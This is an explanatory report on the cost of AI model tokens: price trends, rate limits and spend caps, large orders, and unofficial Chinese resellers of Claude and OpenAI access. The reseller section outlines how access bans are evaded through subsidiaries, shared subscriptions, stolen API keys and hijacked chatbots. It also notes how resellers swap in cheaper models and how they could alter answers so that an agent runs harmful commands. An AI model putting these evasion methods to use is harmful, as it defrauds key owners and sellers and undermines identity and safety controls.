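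Higher effort raises the cost of input as well as reasoning, because longer runs involve more rereading. At Kimi K3's prices, output made up 54% of the cost at low effort and 50% at maximum effort, while the share for cached input rose from 27% to 38%.

Using more tokens can cancel out a price cut. Fable 5.2's input and output tokens cost 20% less than Fable 5.1's. If Fable 5.2 used 25% more of both on a job, the buyer would save nothing, and if it used two and a half times as many, the job would cost twice as much.

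The software around the model also affects the cost. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, splitting a task among several coordinated agents multiplied its cost by 1.7 to 4.0, depending on the group of models.

### Why the price trends disagree

Estimates of how quickly AI is getting cheaper range from about 40% a year to a factor of 900 a year. The estimates hold different things constant.

The estimates of the fastest price declines come from picking a benchmark score and tracking the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* uses this method and reports a drop of more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. The yearly decline ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the score. These figures can overstate the savings on a finished piece of work, because a newer model may use many more tokens to reach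 the same score.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating what it cost to run a whole benchmark. They multiplied the tokens that each model used by the prices at the time, from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted the equation

log(cost) = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub> × performance + β<sub>2</sub> × time

where performance is a transformed benchmark score and β<sub>2</sub> shows how the cost of equal performance changes over time. Their main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, since a buyer looking for value would ignore the others.

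The cost fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, and 11.7 on a set of competition mathematics problems. It fell by 4.7 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, but that estimate rests on 13 data points and its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 32. A factor below 1 means costs rose, so the software data are consistent with no improvement. These estimates leave out models that were poor value, and including them lowers the factors to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6.

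Gundlach and colleagues also tried to separate the causes. They used open-weight models, where competition between hosts limits profit margins, and adjusted for cheaper hardware. About a threefold yearly improvement remained, which they attribute to better algorithms.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold because higher scores take more computation. In the paper's example, if the price of computation falls tenfold but a slightly better score needs a hundred times as much of it, setting a new record costs ten times as much as before. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a conference talk, describes the same two trends and connects them to reasoning models, whose scores improve as users spend more on running them.

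In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) built something closer to an official price index. He estimated how list prices varied with capability across all the models in his data, rather than following the cheapest model at one level. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token at constant quality fell by about 40% a year. The average list price rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of the decline happened in two months, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

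When Zhu handled errors in the capability scores in other reasonable ways, he found that prices fell by between 29% and 59% a year. His slower rate does not contradict the larger figures, because the lowest price for a given score can fall very quickly while the prices of most models on the market stay the same. A buyer gets the full benefit only by switching whenever a cheaper option appears.

Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task, but he could not determine from his data whether it was rising or falling. On a logarithmic scale, one version of the index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79 and a third fell by 0.48, all with margins of error that included zero. He had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to earlier months. In a November revision, he withdrew the result he had first published in August.

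Zhu cites Emberson and Roodman at Epoch, who estimated a much faster fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance, about thirteenfold a year since 2023. For each level, they used the cheapest option across models, effort settings and token budgets. Zhu could not test their finding because his task data include only 14 of the 87 models on their list of cheapest options.

### The hourly cost of an agent

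Ord asked what an agent costs for each hour of human work it replaces. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

METR told Ord that cost data is hard to collect because an agent's success depends on how much it may spend. Near the limit of an agent's ability, a lot of extra spending buys only a small increase in task length. Ord estimated that GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's older o3 model cost $350 an hour, more than a human engineer, on tasks that take a person 90 minutes. Each attempt at such a task therefore cost about $525, and since o3 fails half of them, each success cost about $1,050.

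Ord took figures like these as moderate evidence that hourly costs at the frontier were rising exponentially. If so, part of the growth in what agents can do would come from spending more on each task, and agents might be able to do long tasks well before those tasks became affordable.

A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to the opposite conclusion. It found that the ratio of an agent's cost to a person's for the same task, measured at each model's 50% time horizon, had not risen from one frontier model to the next. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones were no more expensive relative to human labour than shorter ones. Even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

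The capped test is the stronger evidence on whether progress depends on rising spending, because the trend is almost the same with the expensive attempts removed. Ord's figures are still useful to a buyer who wants a model to work at the limit of its ability, where the last increase in task length can cost far more than the average.

Ord has also argued that reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers during training, improves models mainly by making them think for longer, so users pay for the improvement every time they run the model. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, replied in February 2026 with results from FrontierMath, an earlier set of difficult mathematical problems. According to the summary of these results in gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a newer model could match an older one's score while writing much less.

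## Placing a very large order: rate limits, spend caps and scarce capacity

Suppose a company opens accounts with Anthropic and OpenAI on 1 December 2026 and wants to spend $10 million on their best general models. At list prices, $10 million would buy 250 billion output tokens from Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, or about 314,000 runs of the example agent job on Fable 5.2. The company can't spend the money in December through standard accounts, because both sellers limit how fast an account can use tokens and how much it can spend in a month.

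### How the limits work

Rate limits cap how much a customer can use each minute. Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens separately, and OpenAI limits requests and tokens. A customer who exceeds any of these limits gets an error message instead of an answer. The request limit mainly affects programs that send many very short prompts. A new customer using Fable 5.2 on Anthropic's Start tier may send 4,000 requests and 500,000 input tokens a minute, so they reach the request limit first only if their prompts average fewer than 125 tokens.

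Anthropic enforces its limits with a method called the token bucket. The customer's allowance works like a bucket that refills at a steady rate, and each request takes some of it out. If the bucket holds up to L tokens, L is also the limit per minute, and A tokens are left, then after t seconds without use it holds

min(L, A + L × t / 60)

With a limit of 500,000 tokens a minute, the bucket refills at about 8,300 tokens a second, so a customer who sends a 250,000-token prompt has the full allowance back after 30 seconds. If the seller reset the count at the start of each minute, a customer could send two minutes' worth of tokens within a few seconds. Anthropic may also enforce a limit over shorter periods, so that 60 requests a minute becomes one a second.

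Both companies also restrict how quickly a customer's use can grow. OpenAI's *Rate limits*, as of 24 November, advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their use by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Going from one million to 40 million tokens a minute would take ten increases, or two and a half hours. Anthropic lets a customer go one step above their recent peak each minute, and the size of the step depends on the model. Its batch service has no such restriction.

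The spend cap is the most an account can spend in a calendar month. When an Anthropic customer reaches it, the API stops processing their requests until midnight UTC on the first day of the next month, unless Anthropic raises the cap sooner.

Anthropic does not count tokens read from the cache towards its input limits. It gives no technical reason, but these tokens put less load on its chips. The exemption matters a great deal for agents. The example job writes 1 million tokens to the cache, reads 9 million from it and produces 500,000 tokens of output. On Anthropic's Scale tier, an account can use 4 million input tokens and 800,000 output tokens a minute on Fable 5.2, so it can run 1.6 jobs a minute before reaching the output limit. If cache reads counted, the input limit would allow only 0.4 jobs a minute.

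The table shows the tiers, with rate limits for Fable 5.2 at Anthropic and the Astra models at OpenAI. Anthropic's figures come from its *Rate limits* as of 1 December.

| Tier | Monthly spend cap | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Evaluation | Unpublished | Unpublished, below Start | Unpublished, below Start |
| Anthropic Start | $500 | 4,000 | 500,000 input, 100,000 output |
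| Anthropic Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 1.5 million input, 300,000 output |
| Anthropic Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 4 million input, 800,000 output |
| Anthropic Custom | None | Negotiated | Negotiated |
| OpenAI Free | $100 | Not listed | Not listed |
| OpenAI Build | $500 | 5,000 | 1 million |
| OpenAI Launch | $5,000 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| OpenAI Grow | $200,000 | 15,000 | 40 million |

For a large buyer, the spend cap matters more than the rate limits. A Start customer using the full allowance of ordinary input and output on Fable 5.2 would spend $8 a minute and reach the cap in about an hour, while a Scale customer doing the same would spend $64 a minute and reach its higher cap in 52 hours.

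Spread evenly over 11 days, the Bun port would use about 372,000 uncached input tokens and 44,000 output tokens a minute, which is within the Start tier's rate limits for Fable 5.2. But at November prices, the port would cost 178 times the tier's monthly spend cap.

### From deposits to account history

In October 2025, Anthropic customers could raise their monthly spend cap by depositing money. Anthropic's *Rate limits* listed four standard tiers, in which a deposit of $5 gave a cap of $100, $40 gave $500, $200 gave $1,000 and $400 gave $5,000. Customers could not deposit more than their monthly cap, a rule that Anthropic said reduced the risk of overfunding an account.

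By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had replaced these tiers with Start, Build and Scale, plus Custom for accounts with negotiated limits, according to its *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*. It now assigns tiers automatically, based on the customer's API usage and whether the account is in good standing. Customers can't move up by making a deposit or purchase, according to Anthropic's *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* The exception is for organisations that link a Team subscription to claim monthly API credits, which Anthropic moves to at least the Build tier so that they can use the full $500.

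New customers may have to start in the Evaluation tier, which Anthropic describes as part of how it prevents fraud and abuse. A thief with a stolen card can pay a deposit, but a record of ordinary use takes longer to build, which gives the seller time to notice misuse while the sums are still small. Because the limits apply to each organisation, a dishonest buyer also has a reason to open many accounts.

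The change is inconvenient for an honest buyer with a lot of money, because Anthropic's documentation does not say how much history a customer needs for each tier. Customers with enough history can buy far more than before, since the highest standard spend cap is 40 times what it was in October 2025. On Claude Opus 5.5, even the Start tier allows 2 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens a minute, as much as the top tier allowed on Opus 4 a year earlier.

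OpenAI still lets customers move up by paying, and it has made this easier. *How to move up in Usage Tiers*, an undated post on its community forum, quotes an older table in which the top tier had a cap of $10,000 a month and required $1,000 in payments and at least 30 days since the first payment. On 26 September 2026, OpenAI's *Rate limits* still listed the $1,000 requirement but no waiting period, and the cap was $200,000. By late November, $500 in credit purchases was enough for the same cap.

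A new customer with $500 can therefore get permission to spend $200,000 a month at OpenAI on the first day, while one with $10 million may start at Anthropic with a cap of $500 or less. OpenAI says that reaching a tier doesn't guarantee access to every model.

### What $10 million buys in the first month

The company in the example buys $500 of OpenAI credits on 1 December, moves to the Grow tier, and can then spend up to $200,000 that month. If Anthropic places it on the Start tier and keeps it there, it can spend another $500. The total of $200,500 is 2% of its budget.

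That buys about 5 billion output tokens if the company spends everything on output. If it runs the example agent job instead, it gets 5,952 jobs on GPT-6.2 Astra and 15 on Fable 5.2. These jobs would process about 63 billion tokens, of which 54 billion would be cache reads and 3 billion would be output.

If Anthropic moved the account to the Scale tier straight away, the company could spend $400,000 in December. At that pace it would need 25 months to spend $10 million, and by then new models would probably have replaced the ones it wanted.

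The company can get more for the same money if it can wait for answers. The caps are in dollars, so at batch prices $200,000 buys 10 billion output tokens instead of 5 billion. Anthropic's Scale tier allows 500,000 batch requests in the queue at once. Batch processing suits a large archive of documents but not an agent that needs each answer before its next step.

Using more of Anthropic's models wouldn't help, because one spend cap covers all of them. If Anthropic removed the cap but kept the Scale tier's rate limits, the company could spend about $2.8 million on Fable 5.2 in 30 days, excluding cache reads. Opus 5.5 has its own rate limit, which would allow another $3.5 million. The company would still have $3.7 million unspent, so it needs higher rate limits as well as a higher cap.

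### Getting more capacity

Customers can ask Anthropic for higher limits once they are using at least half of their current ones. A buyer with a large budget can also contact the sales team, which can arrange a Custom account with no monthly cap.

In the year to 30 September 2026, about 250 customers each brought Anthropic at least $10 million in revenue, and more than 1,900 brought at least $1 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). A $10 million order would therefore not be unusually large, but the company in the example is unusual because it has no history with the seller and wants to spend a large customer's annual budget in a month.

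A sales contract can also lower the price. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has been encouraging large customers to sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel, in which they commit to a minimum spend in exchange for a discount on tokens. In June 2026 Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted work still to deliver, less than three months' revenue at that quarter's pace. Much of its revenue came from customers who could cut their use or leave with little or no notice. A buyer who signs gives up that freedom, which could be costly if a rival releases a better model or cuts its prices.

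Higher limits don't guarantee that the seller will have enough chips available. Anthropic says that its limits are maximums and that it doesn't promise customers that much use. A buyer who needs a dependable supply can ask for committed capacity, in which the seller agrees to provide a certain amount of service. Anthropic arranges this through its sales team. OpenAI offers Scale Tier on some older models and Reserved Tier on GPT-5.6 and later, and recommends them to large customers who often run into the restrictions on growth.

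Buyers can also order Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which keep a fee on each sale. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026), sales through these companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. A company that already spends heavily with one of them has a contract and a payment record there, which may make a large order easier to arrange.

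Buying through a cloud provider doesn't always avoid the model developer's limits. In May 2026, AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* said that Anthropic set the limits on Claude Platform on AWS. New customers started on the lowest tier and did not move up automatically, so they had to ask an Anthropic account representative for higher limits. On Bedrock, a buyer negotiates with Amazon instead, but Amazon's capacity also depends on having enough chips to run the models.

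The company can also divide its work among several developers, each with its own limits. This is easiest when the tasks are separate and any of the models can do them, but it has to test each model on its work and maintain software for each API. Extra capacity at OpenAI doesn't help if the company wants Fable 5.2 specifically.

The company could plausibly spend $10 million on tokens through these routes within weeks or months, if the sellers accept it as a customer. The order is small compared with their sales, so most of the delay comes from persuading them to trust a new account.

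### An order of $1 billion a month

A much larger order would be limited by the supply of chips. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before its first sale of shares to the public, and from an amended version published a week later. Anthropic's revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Third-quarter revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month, so an order of $1 billion a month would equal about 18% of Anthropic's sales.

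Anthropic had no customer that large. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026) reported that its five biggest customers accounted for about 25% of revenue from January to September, and that none accounted for more than 10%. Revenue for those nine months was about $33.3 billion, so the five spent an average of about $185 million a month each, and the biggest spent at most about $370 million a month. Meta and Microsoft have each been huge customers, and Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) puts such companies' spending in the billions of dollars.

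At list prices, $1 billion would buy about 31 million runs of the example job on Fable 5.2. Spread over 30 days, they would produce 364 million output tokens a minute, about 455 times the Scale tier's limit.

Anthropic's costs give a rough idea of how much computing power a very large order would take. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and had $16.29 billion in revenue, or about 15 cents per dollar of revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). At that ratio, an order of $1 billion a month would cost about $150 million a month to serve, compared with the average of about $400 million a month Anthropic spent on serving all its customers in that period. The ratio covers many models, discounts and subscriptions, so the actual cost could be quite different.

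Anthropic had more computing power than it used for customers. In the same six months, it spent at least $5.9 billion, or almost $1 billion a month, on training, research and its own use of Claude. It could have served the order by moving about 15% of that computing power to the new customer, but this would have slowed work on its next models. A developer that expects its next models to bring in much more money may turn down a profitable order today.

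Anthropic could also rent more chips, but getting them quickly is expensive. It buys much of its computing power 12 to 18 months ahead. When demand exceeds what it has bought, it rents more under short-term agreements, which cost significantly more. The company gave this as the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, although $2 billion in non-cash charges for an employee donation programme also contributed. A buyer who commits to spending $1 billion a month for several years gives the seller a reason to order more chips, whereas one who wants that much capacity for a single month may have to cover the higher cost of short-term rentals.

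### Evidence that sellers ration capacity

Anthropic told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". This is fairly direct evidence of a shortage, and a company can face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors. But strong demand also makes a company more attractive to investors, and the statement doesn't show how many orders Anthropic refused or delayed.

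Judging by the rate limits, the shortage affects some models more than others. The Start tier allows a quarter as many tokens a minute on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5, and the Scale tier allows 40% as many. Anthropic charges twice as much for Fable 5.2 and still sets lower limits, as one would expect if each of its tokens takes more computing power. Anthropic's restrictions on growth are recent, and did not appear in a version of its *Rate limits* from before the release of Fable 5.2 in November.

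OpenAI's documentation lists one error for customers whose traffic grows too quickly and another for when the model is overloaded. A customer can receive either while within their rate limits. Demand can therefore exceed supply at particular moments, as it can in many services, but this alone doesn't prove a lasting shortage.

Some evidence from late 2026 suggests that capacity may be less scarce. Both companies cut the prices of their best models in November, which would be odd if they already had more customers than they could serve. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, and the company reported that lower prices on new models and contractual discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Competition may have forced the price cuts despite the shortage, or more efficient models may have eased the shortage. Supply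 is also growing. Anthropic expected SpaceXAI to finish delivering a very large block of Nvidia chips in December, at a cost of about $3.1 billion a month.

The list price per token therefore applies only up to a certain order size. A buyer can spend a few hundred dollars at that price almost immediately, and up to $200,000 a month at OpenAI after a small initial purchase. Beyond the standard caps, buyers have to negotiate. One who commits for years may pay less than the list price, while one who needs a huge amount at once may pay more or have to wait for chips the seller doesn't yet have.

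## Buying where sale is banned: China's resellers and identity checks

Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell to customers in China, but in 2026 developers there could buy Claude tokens from unofficial resellers for about a seventh of the list price. A ban normally makes a product more expensive. The discount can be explained only by where the resellers get their supply and what they deliver.

### Who may buy

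Each company publishes a list of the countries and regions where it sells. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that customers cannot reach OpenAI's API directly from China, Russia or Iran, and that OpenAI warns it may suspend accounts that use or resell the API from unsupported countries.

Anthropic's list also leaves out China. A Chinese company could still buy Claude through a subsidiary in a supported country until Anthropic closed that route on 5 September 2025 (Qian, 2026, *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*). Anthropic now refuses any organisation that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't buy Claude, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore.

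OpenAI and Google are less strict about ownership. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* compares their policies in mid-2026. OpenAI restricts access in China and Hong Kong but accepts some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its protections. Google permits use in Singapore and Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that the two companies had supplied Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to China's military, but that list governs the Pentagon's own purchases. US export law did not stop American companies from selling AI services to the subsidiaries.

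A large Chinese company could therefore buy access to some frontier models lawfully. Resellers serve customers without a foreign subsidiary and those who want Claude in particular. According to Qian, these customers include students, professors, hobbyists, software developers and businesses.

OpenAI's 2026 terms also forbid customers from renting or reselling accounts and from buying, selling or transferring API keys, the secret codes that identify an account to the seller. *KeyPooling* (2026) notes that the terms allow customers to build products on the API and sell them to their own users. Google bans distillation (training one model on another's outputs), and OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their services to build competing models.

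Most resellers in China also break Chinese rules. China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment, but Qian reports that most resellers skip this without punishment and that larger businesses run a greater risk of being punished.

### The transfer stations

*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes an office building in Beijing's Haidian district where about six tenants sell access to American models. Such resellers advertise openly on GitHub, the shopping site Taobao and the messaging service Telegram. They take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and forward each customer's request through accounts registered abroad.

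Chinese developers call these resellers transfer stations. The customer changes one setting so their software sends requests to the reseller's server instead of Anthropic's. The reseller passes each request to Anthropic under one of its own accounts and returns the answer. Anthropic sees the reseller's account and location but not the customer's.

Most resellers use one-api or a newer version called new-api, according to an investigation by Matt Lenhard summarised in Willison (2026). Both are free, legitimate programs for spreading requests across many accounts. Zhang and colleagues found these programs or their derivatives behind 11 of the 17 resellers they identified.

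A reseller is usually one business in a longer chain. Others supply it with accounts, phone numbers and payment cards, and smaller resellers buy access from it wholesale. Few participants run more than one or two of these businesses. If Anthropic closes a reseller's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian writes that a replacement can be running within hours.

The best evidence of how many people use resellers comes from academic research, because researchers often publish their code. Zhang and colleagues looked at papers from two major AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects that used a language model through an API. Of these, 21 (23%) used at least one unofficial reseller. A wider search found 187 papers that had relied on the 17 resellers by December 2025, mostly by authors in places such as China where sellers restrict access. Researchers may use resellers more or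 less than other customers do, so the 23% figure can't be generalized to the whole market.

### Why the tokens are cheap

Qian gives the usual price as one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens at list price. At about seven yuan to the dollar, the customer pays 14 cents and saves 86%. Some offers go much lower. An extract from Lenhard's investigation posted by skybrian describes a package that offered $3,333 of Anthropic credit for 425 yuan, or about 2 cents per dollar. (The extract gives the rate as 13 cents, apparently because of a mix-up between yuan and dollars.)

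On these figures, $10,000 would buy about 2,200 runs of the example agent job on Claude Fable 5.2 at the usual reseller price, compared with 314 from Anthropic. A reseller that paid list price for the tokens would lose 86 cents on every dollar it spent, so it must either get the tokens for less or deliver something else.

One way resellers get access cheaply is by dividing a subscription among many customers. Anthropic sells a Max plan for $200 a month, and a heavy user can get far more from it than $200 would buy through the API. If a fully used plan provides work that would cost $2,000 at API prices, a reseller could sell that work for 2,000 yuan, or about $286, and make $86 while delivering the genuine model.

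Resellers also collect the $5 of free credit Anthropic gives new API accounts, buy other customers' unused allowances, and use discounts meant for companies and universities. According to Willison's summary, some send requests through customer-service chatbots that companies have left unprotected, so those companies pay for the tokens.

Other supplies come from theft. Criminals can open accounts with stolen cards, or use the service and then ask the card company to reverse the payment. They can also steal an existing customer's API key. The thief can then spend the owner's money until the owner or the seller notices, and gets the owner's rate limits and spend cap without building up an account history. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw in LiteLLM, a program that stores keys for many users, and research on keys that leak through mobile apps. Qian could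 not establish how much of the resellers' supply is stolen.

Resellers may also make money from their customers' data. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a reseller decrypts each request before sending it on over a new connection, so it can read every prompt and answer. Records of programming work are valuable for training other models because they contain real problems and tested solutions. Some Chinese developers told others in their community that resellers profited mainly from selling these records and used cheap tokens to attract customers. Qian found several public datasets of Claude outputs with no clear origin, but no proof that resellers systematically sell their logs.

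### What the customer receives

Customers can't see which model a reseller used, so a reseller can charge for an expensive one and run a cheap one. Zhang and colleagues tested for this between September and December 2025. They bought access to eight models from each of three popular resellers and used fingerprinting, which means sending a fixed set of questions to a service and finding the known model whose answers are most similar.

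In 11 of the 24 cases, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two resellers' GPT-5 resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, and one of these resellers charged OpenAI's full price. The method wrongly flagged only 3% of genuine services in a controlled test, so most of these mismatches are probably real. But four of the 11 matched a newer or larger model from the same developer, so not every mismatch made the customer worse off.

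The genuine model can also perform badly through a reseller. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, although its fingerprint matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced the model's reasoning to save money. Qian treated this result as evidence of model swapping and wrote that the study had audited 17 resellers, but the study tested only three of them in depth.

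*KBF* (2026) reports a lower failure rate in a later audit. It compared resellers' answers to factual questions with those of the official models and found seven of 28 services inconsistent with the model they claimed to offer. Most of the failures involved expensive Claude models, where substituting a cheaper model saves a reseller the most.

Wu and colleagues ran the most recent test, on 20 services that sold GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose 25 questions per model that the official version usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price gave answers that differed measurably from the official model's, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. One discount service answered 41% of the Opus 5 questions correctly, compared with 100% for the official API.

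A gap that large between the groups would arise about 7% of the time even if price made no difference, so the evidence that cheap services are worse is weak at best. Zhang and colleagues found no relationship between price and accuracy, but 24 cases are too few to rule one out. A service can also change over time. When Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, two services went from passing to failing and three from failing to passing.

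A good test result is weak evidence that a service is honest. In simulations, Wu and colleagues replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, which costs a hundredth as much. Their test detected the substitution only 4% of the time. A reseller could cut its token costs by almost a quarter this way with little risk that a customer would catch it.

The number of tokens on the bill can also be wrong. For one short question, OpenAI's API reported 36 input tokens and a discount service reported 4,418, of which 4,224 were cache reads. At OpenAI's list rates, the customer would pay about 17 times as much for the input. The service may have added hidden instructions to the prompt or inflated the count. Its charges matched its advertised price per token, so a customer who checked only the price would not have noticed the extra tokens.

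When requests rotate among accounts, the customer also pays the full input price for text that a previous account had cached, because the next account cannot use that cache. This is especially expensive for an agent.

A simple formula combines these effects. The cost of a finished job from a reseller, as a share of the official cost, is

d × m / s

where

- d is the reseller's price as a share of list price;
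- m is the billed usage, valued at list price, divided by what the official API would have charged;
- s is the reseller's success rate divided by the official model's.

The table applies it to the example job on Fable 5.2, assuming the official model always finishes the job. The last row uses the drop in accuracy from the medical test, which is a severe case.

| Source | Cost per finished job | Share of official cost |
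|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $31.80 | 100% |
| Reseller with genuine model and working cache | $4.54 | 14% |
| Reseller with genuine model but no cache | $14.29 | 45% |
| Reseller with no cache and 44% of the success rate | $32.47 | 102% |

A good reseller can therefore give a customer much more capability per dollar than Anthropic's lawful customers get, but a bad one may save the customer nothing. The ban sends more customers to resellers, but the low prices come from cheap or stolen supplies, substitution and possibly data sales. Half of the services that Wu and colleagues bought from undercut the official price, even though they were English-language services and every request was sent from the United States, where the official models are on sale.

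A better measure would be the markup charged by a reseller that paid list price and delivered the genuine model. But a markup alone doesn't show that the model is genuine. One reseller in Zhang and colleagues' study charged 9% more than OpenAI for GPT-4o mini, yet the answers it returned most resembled those of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model.

Customers also take on risks that the price doesn't reflect. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off* points out that programmers who use an unvetted reseller may be sending their company's private code to someone with no duty to protect it. Because an agent carries out the commands it receives, a dishonest reseller could also make it run something harmful by altering an answer. Wu and colleagues found no harmful additions in 3,332 answers to ordinary programming requests, although four services returned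 attempts to use tools that the customer had switched off. Customers may also lose their prepaid balance if a reseller closes, as four of the 17 in the earlier study had by the time it was published.

### Identity checks

In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations that want to use its most advanced models through the API to submit a physical identity document. Wallstreetcn's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* reports that the process takes a few minutes and that each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI said it aimed to prevent unsafe use while keeping advanced models available to developers.

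Anthropic introduced identity checks for some Claude users in April 2026. These users have to photograph a passport, driving licence or national identity card and take a live selfie (Free Press Journal, 2026). Anthropic may ask for this when someone uses certain advanced features, during routine checks for abuse, or for safety and legal reasons. Users can retry after a failed attempt, but Anthropic may restrict or ban those who can't complete the check, are under 18 or live in an unsupported region.

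Persona, an identity-verification company, collects and stores the images. Anthropic doesn't train models on them but can view them when a user appeals, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026). Many users objected to the checks over privacy, and some said they would cancel their subscriptions.

On 10 June 2026, Anthropic emailed users about a new privacy policy that would take effect on 8 July. It covers age and identity checks, which Anthropic expected to use more widely as agents took on more complex tasks. The policy applies to consumer accounts but not to business customers, who have separate commercial contracts, as Huxiu's *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026) explains.

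Even without identity checks, sellers have some information about business customers because they authenticate accounts and keep records of use. OpenAI, for example, normally stores abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days. *Beyond Training* (2026) distinguishes this from full know-your-customer (KYC) rules, which require banks to establish who their customers are. If an account belongs to a reseller, a log can show that the account made a request, but not who wrote it.

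Resellers were still advertising openly in November 2026, 19 months after OpenAI's 90-day rule began, although Huxiu had predicted that the rule would shut down those who depend on large numbers of accounts. The rule may still have raised resellers' costs, depending on how they get their supply.

A reseller who charges one yuan per dollar of credit gets about 71 cents for a $5 free credit, so an identity check that costs even a few dollars to pass makes reselling free credits unprofitable. A shared subscription earns enough to cover a more expensive check. Qian mentions an earlier black market in which traders collected iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30. If an identity for a Claude account cost $30, the reseller in the subscription example would recover that within weeks, since it is about a third of the first month's profit.

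The 90-day rule has a similar weakness. It limits how many organisations one document can verify, but an account in OpenAI's top tier can spend $200,000 a month, so a reseller with a few large accounts needs few documents. However, OpenAI may find it easier to detect heavy use by many unrelated customers.

Checks that apply only to some users also miss people. Qian wrote that she could still use Claude in mainland China without having to show identification. But *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* describes frequent complaints on Chinese social media about sudden suspensions, and reports that Anthropic enforces its restrictions more aggressively than other Western companies do.

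Stricter checks can also hurt people who never use AI. Qian describes brokers who recruit people in poorer countries to pass identity checks for a buyer. The buyer can later use the same face and documents to open a fraudulent bank account, leaving the recruited person to deal with the consequences.

### The dispute over mandatory KYC

The companies introduced these checks voluntarily, and some writers want governments to require them, partly because other safeguards depend on knowing the customer. A seller that detects an attempt to design a weapon can close the account, but this achieves little if the same person can open another. Qian points out that a terrorist could use the same resellers as an ordinary Chinese programmer. She thinks this undermines safety plans that rely on monitoring and account bans, though she also doubts that stricter checks would stop determined users.

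The Atlantic Council similarly argues that a blocked company can get around country-based rules by buying through a subsidiary in a permitted country. A seller therefore needs to know who will use the service and whether it can trust them, and it can't learn either from a billing address in Singapore.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) makes a more detailed proposal, which would require cloud companies to identify customers whose use of computing power exceeds a set threshold, record what they plan to do, and check their names against international watchlists. Unverified customers could not exceed the threshold, and authorities could trace or withdraw access. The threshold is aimed at people who train large models and would exempt most customers. Someone who buys answers from an existing model can do harm with much less computing power, so a rule for model APIs would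 need a different threshold.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably tell which users were foreign. This gave advocates of identity checks another argument, since Anthropic might have kept serving Americans with better identity records.

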